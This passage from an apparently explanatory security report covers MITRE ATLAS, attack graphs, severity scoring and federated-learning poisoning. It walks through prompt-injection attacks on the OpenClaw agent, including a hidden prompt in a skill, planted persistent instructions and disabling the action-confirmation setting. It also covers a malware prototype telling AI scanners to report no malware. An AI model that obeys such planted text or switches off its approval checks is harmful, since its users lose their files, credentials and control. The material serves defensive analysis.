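The July file lists 37 mitigations. MITRE links each one to the techniques it works against, usually with a sentence explaining how. For example, it links deepfake detection to evasion, and it links a limit on an agent's tool calls to attacks that run up the victim's computing costs.

ATLAS case studies describe whole attacks, step by step. Each step has a tactic, a technique, a short description and a pointer to the next step, so a program can read the case as a small graph. Engineers have built rule engines on this data. MITRE classes each case as either an incident involving a real attacker or an exercise by researchers or testers.

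MITRE introduced a maturity label in version 5.0.0 of the ATLAS data in September 2025 to show the level of evidence for a technique (*Updates*, 2025).

| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red team exercise (a test by friendly attackers) or a demonstration on a realistic system |
| Realised | A real attacker has used it in an incident |

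The label helps a team separate laboratory results from attacks on real victims. It doesn't measure how common an attack is, since one documented incident is enough for the top level. It also depends on what people have documented. For example, MITRE rates searching a company's technical blog for clues as only feasible, although some attacker has very likely done it.

### Evading a malware classifier, step by step

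An early case study covers Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used machine learning to score files. In 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian security company Skylight Cyber looked for a way to make it accept malware. MITRE divides their work into six steps.

| Step | Tactic | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Read public talks and patent filings about the detector |
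| 2 | AI model access | Obtained the product |
| 3 | Discovery | Switched on detailed logging, which exposed how the model scored files |
| 4 | Resource development | Worked out which features helped or hurt a file's score, and found a second model that could overrule the first |
| 5 | AI attack staging | Added features of known good files to malware |
| 6 | Defence evasion | Got the malware through, because the second model's approval cancelled the first model's verdict |

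The attack added strings of text to malware and exploited the model's strong bias towards one particular game. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, it worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, pointed out that attackers could append the strings without rewriting their malware.

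The researchers could carry out the first five steps on their own copy of the product, so a company that used Cylance could not have noticed the attack until the sixth. The vendor had more control because it had decided how much the logs revealed and had let one model overrule the other. A reviewer could have questioned both decisions without knowing about adversarial examples.

Cylance began sending out a patch automatically on 21 July 2019. CERT/CC was unsure whether the patch would stop similar attacks and advised customers to add other layers of detection, such as scanning at the email server.

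Malware authors have since tried the same idea on language models. In June 2025 the security company Check Point found a prototype containing an instruction for any AI system examining it to answer that there was no malware. The instruction did not work on the models Check Point tested.

### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, first called ClawdBot, is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. It can run commands, read files and send messages, and users extend it with downloadable add-ons called skills. MITRE (2026) examined four attacks on it, dated between 25 January and 3 February, and published the results on 9 February.

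Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, carried out the first two attacks. In the first, he found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet, some with no login. Their configuration files held credentials for other services. He could also use the chat window to tell the agents to run commands, which in at least one case gave him full control of the container, the isolated environment around the agent. In the second, he published a skill with a hidden prompt that made the agent run a command. He exploited flaws in the skill registry to push the download count above 4,000 within an hour, which made the skill look trustworthy. He recorded 16 real users who downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours.

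The company DepthFirst showed that an attacker could take over OpenClaw if the victim clicked one malicious link. A script in the victim's browser stole OpenClaw's access token, turned off the setting that asks the user to confirm actions, and ran commands outside the container. The security company HiddenLayer built a web page with text that imitated the agent's internal control markers. The agent then ran a script that planted instructions in its future prompts, which let the attacker keep sending it new commands.

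MITRE's report arranges the weaknesses by tactic, with a mitigation where one was known. The table shortens it.

| Tactic | Weakness in OpenClaw | Suggested mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Search results, messages and skills can carry instructions that the agent follows | Filters around the model, no tool use on untrusted data, narrower permissions |
| Execution | Injected prompts and malicious links set off actions | The same filters and tool limits for prompts; for links, still under investigation |
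| Persistence | The memory holds web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills without distinction, and nothing expires | Better protected memory, logging, separate components for separate jobs |
| Privilege escalation | An attacker can make commands run outside the container | Still under investigation |
| Defence evasion | An attacker can turn off the agent's security features through the agent itself | Still under investigation |
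| Credential access | One agent has the files, the credentials and the network connection | Narrower permissions |
| Collection and exfiltration | The agent can send data out without asking anyone | Human approval |
| Impact | The agent can delete data without asking anyone | Human approval, narrower permissions |

The team identified seven new techniques. Techniques that recurred across the investigation included direct and indirect prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing its configuration. Sundar (2026) announced in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team had deduced "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". A chokepoint is a step that many attack routes share, so blocking it closes all of them. Neither the announcement nor the report lists techniques under that name, but the recurring ones are the obvious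 candidates.

DepthFirst's attack went through the browser and, as MITRE describes it, needed no injected prompt, so even a perfect filter for hostile text would not have stopped it. All four attacks ended with commands running on a machine, so a control on running commands looks more promising than a text filter, as long as nobody can switch it off by changing the agent's configuration, as DepthFirst did. In February MITRE listed no mitigation for that change. By July it at least recommended a test in which testers try to alter an agent's settings, tools and approval rules, and the owners then fix whatever let them succeed.

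MITRE's claim that platforms like OpenClaw open "entirely new exploit execution paths" which traditional security models do not cover is only partly true of these cases. O'Reilly's first attack began with control panels that had no working login, and DepthFirst's began with a known type of browser flaw. An ordinary STRIDE review of the control panel would probably have identified both. The new element was how much an attacker could do after getting in, because the agent already had the user's credentials and would run commands on request.

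The evidence is also thin for a claim about what attackers rely on. It consists of four demonstrations by one independent researcher and two companies within ten days. Sundar calls them incidents, but MITRE classifies all four as exercises in its data file. They show what skilled people tried first on a newly popular product, and criminals with other aims may prefer other methods.

### Growth and the shift towards agents

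Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the OpenClaw report was MITRE's first rapid response report. They also write that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that users can now filter its techniques by maturity. The 2021 figures come from MITRE (2021), and the July 2026 figures come from a count of the entries in the data file.

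| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| July 2026 (2026.07) | 16 | 101 | 77 | 37 | 68 |

In ten months the number of techniques rose by about half and the number of case studies doubled. Much of the growth came early, since Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* already lists 84 techniques for November 2025. Published totals differ partly because some writers include sub-techniques. EC-Council, a training company, gives 170 techniques for a release with 57 case studies. Counted the same way, the July file has 178.

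The number of tactics fell and then recovered. The first release took all 14 of its conventional tactics from ATT&CK, and MITRE seems to have dropped some of them later. In the current file, privilege escalation and credential access date from October 2023, command and control from April 2024, and lateral movement from October 2025. These tactics describe an intruder who gains more control or moves from one system to another. They matter far more when the target is an agent with passwords than when it is a classifier that only returns a label.

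The techniques added in version 5.0.0 show the same change. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, stealing credentials from that configuration or from documents the agent searches, and sending data out through its tools. None of these requires the attacker to change the model's parameters or to study its errors the way Ashkenazy and Zini did. Attackers often still get in through the model, because it cannot reliably separate instructions from the other text it reads. But the damage occurs in the user's files, accounts and mailboxes, where many of the useful controls also apply.

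MITRE added 26 case studies between December 2025 and July 2026, and more than half of them concern agents or assistants connected to tools. It classes 19 of the 26 as exercises and 7 as incidents. The incidents are quite varied:

- Someone published a connector between AI agents and the email service Postmark under the company's name. It worked properly until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then a new version began copying every email to the attacker.
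- An intruder added a prompt to Amazon's coding assistant that told an agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the code to users, but it failed because of a syntax error.
- Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers.
- Two cases involve malware that used an AI service, one to receive its orders and one to write its commands. The AI system was the attacker's tool in both, and the victim was an ordinary computer.

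The other two are the malware prototype that Check Point found and a group that used stolen credentials to get past the safety rules of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

Exercises make up a larger share of the cases in ATLAS than in ATT&CK. Researchers choose fashionable products and publish what works, while companies that suffer an attack often keep quiet about it. How often a technique appears in ATLAS therefore reflects researchers' interests more than criminals' habits. MITRE has tried to get more reports from victims through a scheme for sharing incidents in protected or anonymised form, described in a MITRE fact sheet.

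### Objections and replies

ATLAS records attacks only after someone has carried them out or shown that they work, so it cannot predict new ones. A team that read the 2021 release would have found nothing about poisoned skills. The "feasible" label reduces this limitation a little by letting MITRE include techniques from research before any criminal is known to have used them. Case studies can also appear late. MITRE published the OpenClaw cases within two weeks, but its case study of EchoLeak, an attack that could extract company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through a single email, dates from June 2026, about 13 months after the discovery. Monthly releases can shorten such delays only if someone writes up the cases.

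ATLAS does not rank risks. MITRE suggests using maturity as a proxy for likelihood, which is reasonable when nothing better exists, but maturity does not measure harm. For example, a successful prompt injection might embarrass the owner of an online shop if its chatbot can only tell customers the opening hours, but it could ruin the business if the chatbot has access to its bank account. The ATLAS entry is the same in both cases.

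A third complaint is that ATLAS prescribes no security programme. It does not put its mitigations in order, set a minimum or assign responsibility for them, so a team cannot tell when it has done enough. Teams that use the catalogue as a checklist may also overestimate their defences. In a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, Sundar's colleagues at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense found that high coverage of ATT&CK techniques can mask gaps in how well the defences work. A team can also test its defences directly, and Cunningham and Dotter describe work on playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

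Some critics sell competing frameworks, which gives them a reason to stress what ATLAS lacks. Contributors have interests too. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE to adapt techniques from its own attack matrix into ATLAS. The objections above are sound whoever makes them, but they are mostly that ATLAS, a catalogue, is not a risk method or a control framework. The usual reply is that teams should combine it with those. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes the catalogue as a complement to ATT&CK and recommends it for supporting threat modelling, partly because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks.

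The OpenClaw maintainers' draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* uses the catalogue together with data flow diagrams to cover the agent, its gateway, the chat connections and the skill marketplace. DepthFirst's attack shows why an analyst needs data flow diagrams, ATT&CK and ATLAS. The attack crossed the trust boundary between the user's browser and the gateway, which an analyst can mark on a data flow diagram. ATT&CK covers the malicious link and the stolen token, and ATLAS covers the change to the agent's configuration. Neither catalogue rates how bad the result would be, because that depends on what the agent can reach on the particular machine, so someone still has to estimate impact and likelihood for each installation.

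## A production machine learning system in an attack graph

A list that rates each threat separately does not show how an attacker could combine them. Suppose the online shop's security team gives a known flaw in the web server a moderate rating because the server stores no card numbers. It gives a flaw in the order database a low rating because nobody outside the company's network can reach it. It ranks poisoning of the fraud model last because strangers cannot change the labels that mark past orders as fraudulent. Each rating is reasonable, but an attacker who takes over the web server can reach the database from there, change the labels and wait for the next monthly retraining. Jaal and Bahsi found one such link between threats by hand, from eavesdropping to evasion, and a program can search for these links in an attack graph.

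### Facts, rules and a goal

A logical attack graph contains every route from a system's present state to an attacker's goal that follows from a given set of rules. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) describes three kinds of node. Primitive facts describe the system, for example that the web server runs a certain version of Apache or that a firewall lets it connect to the database. Derived facts describe what an attacker can gain, such as the ability to run commands on the web server, and one of them is the attacker's goal. Rules connect the two, and each rule is one attack step. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold (a logical AND), but a derived fact needs only one applicable rule that leads to it (an OR).

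MulVAL is an open-source tool that builds these graphs. It takes facts from network scanners and public databases of software flaws, and applies rules to derive new facts. Under one general rule, an attacker can run commands on a machine if they can reach the port of a program on it that accepts network connections and has a flaw outsiders can exploit to gain privileges. Those commands may let the attacker reach another machine, where the same rule can apply again. MulVAL's running time grows polynomially with the size of the network, while some other tools need exponential time to list all the routes.

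### What the machine learning extension adds

The original MulVAL treats a training set as an ordinary file. Its attack graph can show that an attacker can edit the file, but not that the edit will change the decisions of a model on a different machine.

Bitton and colleagues added the missing facts and rules. They identified 15 assets by comparing research projects with production systems, using Uber's and Google's platforms as references. A researcher may train one model by hand on one computer, but a production system also has a feature store (a shared database of prepared model inputs), a model repository, performance monitoring and automatic retraining, which give an attacker more places to start.

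The extension covers 21 attack techniques: 5 for evasion, 8 for poisoning and 8 for extracting data or the model. One of the last group is simply to break in and copy the files. Shortened a little, the rule for an evasion attack that uses only the model's final answers looks like this:

```
evasionAttack(Attacker, Model) :-
    malicious(Attacker),
    model(Model),
    vulModel(Model, evasionVulnerability),
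    queryAccess(Attacker, Model, decision),
    taskKnowledge(Attacker, Model).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Under this rule, a malicious person can evade a model if the model exists, is open to evasion and answers that person's queries, and the person knows what task it performs. A rule for poisoning has ten conditions, including that the attacker has similar data to train a substitute model, permission to write to the training data and labels, and some access to the finished model, and that the owner keeps retraining the model. If the shop never retrained its fraud model, the graph would contain no attack path that uses this rule.

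To rate how severe each attack is, Bitton and colleagues asked eight security and machine learning experts to compare attributes in pairs, such as whether an attacker would find it harder to obtain a similar dataset or to manipulate what a sensor records. Experts whose answers contradicted each other too much had to revise them. Agreement among the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Model extraction by queries scored 8.0 and the evasion attack above 7.9, while poisoning scored between 5.6 and 6.8 because the attacker must be able to write to the training set. The experts also thought attacks were much harder when the owner tries each new model on a small share of live traffic before adopting it. These ratings are informed opinion, and the experts may well share the same mistakes because they have read the same papers.

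The graph uses coarser numbers. A conventional flaw that is easy to exploit gets a probability of 0.71, a moderately difficult one 0.61 and a difficult one 0.35. For attacks on models, the same three values represent how well the attack performs.

### Two routes through a demonstration network

Bitton and colleagues tried the extension on a small network they had designed to be vulnerable. A web server and a prediction service sit between two firewalls and can be reached from the internet. The feature store, the training server and the model repository are behind the inner firewall. The web server runs a flawed version of Apache, and the feature store is open to SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into its input. A new model goes into service every hour.

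The attacker's goal was to make the model give a wrong answer. The analysis included only two of the 21 techniques, and MulVAL found a route to the goal for each. On the query route, the attacker poses as an ordinary client and sends inputs until the model gets one wrong. On the poisoning route, the attacker takes over the web server, uses it to connect to the feature store, changes the training data by SQL injection and waits for the next model to be trained.

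| Route | Weaknesses and their probabilities | Chance of success | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Evasion (0.6) | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Poisoning | Web server (0.71), feature store (0.61), poisoning (0.35) | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.1 |

Risk is an attack's chance of success multiplied by its impact. Poisoning does more harm than the query route, but the attacker has to exploit three weaknesses, which lowers the chance of success. Bitton and colleagues therefore recommend dealing with the query route first.

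That ranking depends on one of the three probabilities, and its value is doubtful. The demonstration gives the poisoning attack, which has low performance, a probability of 0.35, but the formula in the same paper assigns 0.71 to low performance. The formula is probably a mistake, since a weak attack should not be the most likely to succeed. But with 0.71, the poisoning route also has a risk of 0.2, and the two routes tie.

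The ranking also doesn't account for how difficult each repair is. Updating Apache closes the poisoning route, and so does fixing the feature store. Nobody can patch the query route in the same way, because the attacker uses the service as a customer would. A team would reasonably install the Apache update first, although it removes the smaller risk. The inner firewall also lets the prediction service connect to the feature store, so a newly discovered flaw in the prediction service's software could open a third route. The team would find that route by running MulVAL again after the next scan.

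### How routes combine

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A fraudster wants to get a fraudulent order past the shop's model and has two routes:

- Steal an employee's password (probability 0.5) and use it to change the training labels (0.4). The chance of completing both steps is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.
- Take over an old customer account (0.3) and find a kind of order that the model lets through (0.5). The chance is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

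If the routes are independent, both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. Bitton and colleagues use the same arithmetic, multiplying at every AND node and applying an equivalent formula at every OR node.

If the shop gives its employees physical login keys, a stolen password becomes useless. This closes the label route and lowers the combined chance from 0.32 to 0.15. Protecting old customer accounts instead would lower it only to 0.2, so the keys are the better purchase if both cost the same. A cheaper measure that only halves the chance of password theft, to 0.25, would lower the combined chance to 1 − (0.9 × 0.85) = 0.235.

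Independence is a strong assumption here, and an analyst who makes it wrongly can badly underestimate the value of a repair. Suppose the fraudster finds the right kind of order by reading the model's logged scores, and needs the same stolen password to open the logs. The two steps with probability 0.5 are then a single event, and the combined chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.29. That is close to the 0.32 calculated under independence, but the login keys now close both routes and reduce the chance to zero instead of 0.15.

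The input numbers are no more reliable. If all four probabilities are 0.1 higher, the combined chance rises from 0.32 to 0.47, and if all four are 0.1 lower, it falls to 0.19. Few analysts could justify a guess to within 0.1. An attacker can also repeat an attack on a model. An attack that works one time in ten has a 0.88 probability of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A single probability for such a step means little unless the analyst also states how many attempts the attacker could make before someone at the shop noticed.

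### Rules compiled from ATLAS

Another way to deal with unreliable probabilities is to avoid using them. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) presents a rule engine that rates how feasible each ATLAS technique is, given the controls a project can prove it has.

An assessor inspects specified files, such as dependency lists and security policies, and scores each control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). For limits on queries, for example, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to behaviour. The engine then combines the controls into ATLAS mitigations. If a mitigation requires several controls, the weakest determines its strength, but if some controls can replace each other, the strongest of those counts. Each technique has core and optional mitigations. If any core mitigation is absent,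 the technique gets the highest feasibility score, 3. It gets 0 only if every core mitigation scores 3 and every optional one at least 2. The system's owner rates impact separately.

Huang and colleagues used a solver to search all possible scores for violations of four properties:

- every value stays between 0 and 3
- every set of scores produces a result
- the engine applies its rules in the declared order
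- strengthening a control never makes an attack more feasible

The solver ran 302 checks and found no violation, which proves that the engine follows its own rules. The checks don't show that the rules are good, since an engine that linked a technique to the wrong controls could pass all 302.

The trial covered 54 techniques in five open-source projects. The team could assess only 15 of the framework's 62 controls because the rest seldom leave traces in public code. If it found no evidence of a control, it counted that control as absent. It then recalculated the ratings as if up to eight controls, including vulnerability scanning and fixed software versions, were at full strength.

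| Project | Techniques rated 3, before and after | Techniques rated 0, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| KServe (serves models) | 19 → 19 | 2 → 9 |
| vLLM (serves language models) | 25 → 25 | 0 → 9 |
| Ultralytics (image recognition) | 42 → 38 | 0 → 9 |
| TorchServe (serves models) | 30 → 25 | 0 → 9 |
| Cassava example (classifies leaves) | 54 → 43 | 0 → 9 |

General good practice helped, but at least 19 techniques in every project kept the worst rating because a core mitigation was still missing. The team also added an automatic inventory of software components and a code scanner to copies of KServe and vLLM. In each, the rating of one technique out of 54 changed from 1 to 0. The cassava project scored worst initially, partly because it is a small example application with almost no security documents.

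The engine always produces the same ratings from the same control scores, but a person has to assign those scores. A second assessor gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases, and in only 7 of 15 for KServe. Huang and colleagues find this acceptable because all but one of the 12 disagreements were by a single level. However, in 7 of the 12, one assessor gave a zero, and a zero can move a technique straight to the highest rating. Rerunning the engine with the second assessor's scores would show how much the disagreements affect the ratings.

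The choice of rules also has a large effect on the scores. When the team treated every control as irreplaceable, all 54 techniques scored 3 in all five projects, both before and after the improvements. Huang and colleagues criticise the earlier attack graph method for its subjective weights, but they acknowledge that their own rules also contain policy choices. They record these choices in a versioned file so that an auditor can see them. Their engine rates each technique separately, so it could not have found the route from the web server through the feature store to the model.

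### Severity scores for models and agents

Security teams usually rate individual flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score reflects how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. This works well for the flaw in Apache, which affects particular versions and is fixed by an update.

CVSS works badly for the photo that fools Husky AI. Under the conventional definition of integrity, the photo does no damage, so it scores 0. The weakness also can't be tied to a faulty version, because other image classifiers share it. An attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the harm depends on what people do with the classifier's answer. CVSS has optional metrics for adjusting a score to a particular site, but the base score doesn't include them.

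Some organisations are therefore designing new scales. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks based on the capabilities an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. It released the current version, 0.8, on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security company Spektion describes it as early-stage.

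AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds part of the distance to 10:

*uplift* = (10 − *CVSS*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

*AIVSS* = (*CVSS* + *uplift*) × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each of which the assessor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, contact with other agents and the ability to modify itself. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 without effective mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

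In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 and the final score is 7.1. For such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because fixing the technical flaw alone would not reduce the risk much.

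| OWASP example | CVSS | *F* | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of tools | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Poisoned memory | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Missing logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Shifted goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The formula makes agents look more dangerous, but it is less clear that it helps a team decide what to fix first. In OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS rates three findings critical, three high, three medium and one low, whereas AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. Only one pair changes places in the ranking, although OWASP expects the new scores to reorder findings significantly. The scale is also of little use for an ordinary classifier, which has few of the ten factors, so the photo that fools Husky AI would still score close to 0.

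The values of *M* also need testing. Strong mitigations (*M* = 0.67) would reduce the tool misuse example from 9.9 to 6.6, below its CVSS score of 9.4, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor. The designers chose 0.67 by consensus and plan to adjust it once organisations report how well their mitigations work.

OWASP also warns that moving from 5 to 6 on the AIVSS scale does not represent the same increase in harm as moving from 9 to 10, so analysts should not average the scores or use decimals to rank findings within a severity band. For the same reason, they cannot divide a score by ten and use the result as a probability in an attack graph.

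## Training shared among many parties, analysed with the NIST taxonomy

The attack graph rules of Bitton and colleagues list what an attacker needs for each step, such as permission to write to the training data. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning gives these conditions general names. These names are harder to apply when many parties train one model together, because some of those parties may want to damage it.

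### How the taxonomy describes an attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by five properties. The table applies them to the fraudster whose order got past the online shop's model.

| Property | Possible values | The fraudster's order |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive AI (models that classify or forecast) or generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) | Predictive |
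| Stage of the lifecycle | Training or deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise; for generative AI, also misuse | Integrity violation |
| Capabilities | What the attacker can control or reach | Testing data control, query access |
| Knowledge | White-box, grey-box or black-box | Black-box |

For predictive AI, the taxonomy lists six capabilities:

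- Training data control: the attacker can add or change training examples.
- Model control: the attacker can change the parameters, for instance by sending false updates during shared training.
- Testing data control: the attacker can change inputs at the time of use.
- Source code control: the attacker can change the training program or a library it relies on.
- Query access: the attacker can send inputs and read the answers.
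- Label limit: the attacker can supply examples but not their labels. This is really a restriction. It applies, for example, to someone who uploads files to a malware-sharing service, where antivirus programs assign the labels.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and its defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and uses the same interface as any customer. A grey-box attacker has any level of knowledge in between, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its parameters. White-box knowledge is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test defences against the worst case.

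### Evasion and poisoning as formulas

Researchers usually write evasion as an optimisation problem for the attacker:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ*, subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is the original input, *y* is its correct label, *f* is the trained model and *L* is again the model's error. The attacker adds a change *δ*, whose size ‖*δ*‖ can be at most *ε*. FGSM, one of the attacks in the pedestrian detection test, takes a single step towards solving this problem. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many steps and brings the picture back within the limit after each one.

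The limit *ε* keeps the change too small for people to notice, but real attackers often don't need it to be that small. The man who wore wigs to fool ID.me's face recognition made a large change, so a defence that holds for every *δ* below *ε* might not have stopped him.

Poisoning requires two nested problems, because the attacker chooses the data and the owner then trains on it:

maximise *L*(*V*; *θ′*) over *P*, where *θ′* is the *θ* that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*; *θ*)

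*D* is the clean training data, *P* is the set of examples the attacker adds (usually limited in number), and *D* ∪ *P* is the two together. *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and *θ′* for the parameters that training produces. *V* is the set of inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. It contains all inputs if the attacker wants to make the model useless, and only a few if the attack is targeted.

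Suppose a simple house-price estimator always predicts the average of its training prices, which is the single number with the smallest squared error. Its training data contains nine real sales at £200,000. An attacker can add one false sale, but prices above £1 million are rejected. The most damaging choice is £1 million, which raises every estimate to £280,000. The effect of each choice is harder to work out for a neural network, so attackers with limited knowledge often prepare poisoned data on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one.

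### Who is inside the trust boundary

| Way of learning | Inside the boundary | Outside it | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central supervised training | The owner's staff and training machines | People and websites that supply data | Training data control, sometimes with a label limit |
| Federated learning | The server that combines the updates | The participants, who train on their own machines | Training data control and model control |
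| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | The owner's staff and training machines | People who compare the model's answers | Training data control |
| Reinforcement learning with answers from many computers | Each participant's own model and reward rule | The other participants | Training data control |

Attackers have many opportunities to poison a model even in central training, where the owner can inspect every example before using it. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others who submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to a virus-sharing platform until the VirusTotal service misclassified it. Both systems kept learning from new data after their release.

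In federated learning, many parties train one model without pooling their data. Google uses it to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, Apple uses it to personalise Siri, and WeBank uses it to rate the credit of small companies, according to *SoK* (2025), a systematic comparison of attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues. The server never receives the training examples, so its owner can't check them. A dishonest participant can train normally on false data, or skip the training and send the server a made-up update.

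### One bad update among ten

A round of federated learning has three steps.

1. The server sends the current parameters to a group of participants, known as clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, which is the difference between its new parameters and the old ones.
3. The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule, usually an average, and adds the result to the shared model.

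If nine honest clients each send an update of 1 for a parameter and a tenth client sends −50, the equally weighted mean is (9 − 50) / 10 = −4.1. The parameter moves about four times as far as it should, and in the wrong direction. The tenth client can produce any mean *m* by sending 10*m* − 9. If it does this for every parameter, it replaces the shared model with one of its own choice.

The median of the same ten updates is 1. Taking the median is one of several robust aggregation rules, which limit how far a minority of bad updates can move the result. Researchers call clients that send bad updates Byzantine, whether they are malicious or broken.

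| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all updates | −4.1 |
| Clipping | Limits each update, here to between −2 and 2, and then averages | 0.7 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest | 1 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1 |
| Krum | Keeps the one update that is closest to its nearest neighbours | 1 |

An update of −50 is a crude attack, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues find that the median and Krum deal well with crude attacks, including random noise and updates with the sign reversed. More recent attackers imitate honest clients. In the "mimic" attack, they copy one honest client's update, which gives that client too much influence, and no rule can tell the copy from the original. Most robust rules only guarantee a result within some distance of the honest mean, and another attack exploits this margin. If the honest mean is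 0.1 and the rule can be wrong by 0.3, the result could be −0.2, which makes the model worse.

The number of clients affects how realistic these attacks are. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker usually needs a large percentage of the clients to ruin a federated model's overall accuracy. To control 10% of the clients, an attacker would have to compromise one hospital out of ten or 100,000 phones out of a million. Most backdoors fade if the attacker's clients don't take part regularly, but they last longer if the attacker puts them in parameters that honest clients seldom change.

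### What robust aggregation costs

Robust aggregation rules work best when honest clients send similar updates. *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains that these updates often differ, because a phone's data reflects its owner's habits and a hospital's scans reflect the local population. Suppose eight hospitals send an update of 0, and two that treat a disease rare elsewhere send 10. The mean is 2, but the median and Krum both give 0, so the model learns nothing from the two hospitals even though nobody has attacked it.

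Differences between honest clients also make malicious updates harder to detect. The "A Little is Enough" attack shifts each parameter from the honest mean by only a fraction of the standard deviation (a measure of how much the honest updates vary). With 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, the published formula gives a fraction of about 0.39. If the honest updates follow a normal distribution, about 26 of the 75 honest clients are further out on the same side. Together with the 25 malicious clients, they form a majority of 51, so the median lands on the attacker's value.

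If the honest mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, this attack lowers the median only to 0.96. With the same rule and number of attackers but a standard deviation of 5, the median falls to about −1 and the model moves backwards.

*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which Krum, the median and the geometric median (a version of the median that treats each update as a single point) were much less accurate when clients had different kinds of data. In one experiment in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), two robust methods failed to converge on such data even with no attack, and their accuracy stayed at or below 50% under every attack.

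Average results can also hide a serious weakness. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) compares aggregation rules under six attacks. A rule based on the geometric median kept accuracy above 90% under five of them but fell to 9% under the sixth, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. The trimmed mean stayed above 90% under four attacks and fell to 75% and 34% under the other two. The worst result matters most because an attacker who knows the rule will choose the attack that works best against it.

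The last two papers each propose a new rule and report that it outperforms older ones. These reports warrant some caution because, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues, researchers usually test defences in isolation and against few attacks. Their benchmark compares 17 defences and 15 attacks under the same conditions, and a team choosing a rule could run it with data divided as it is among the team's own clients.

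### Hiding updates from the server

So far the server has been inside the trust boundary. But because updates depend on the training data, a curious server can reconstruct a good deal about individual records from updates alone, according to *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026). A group of hospitals may therefore trust the server to combine their updates but not to read them.

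Secure aggregation solves this by revealing only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose A and B agree on 7, A and C on 20, and B and C on 4.

| Client | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
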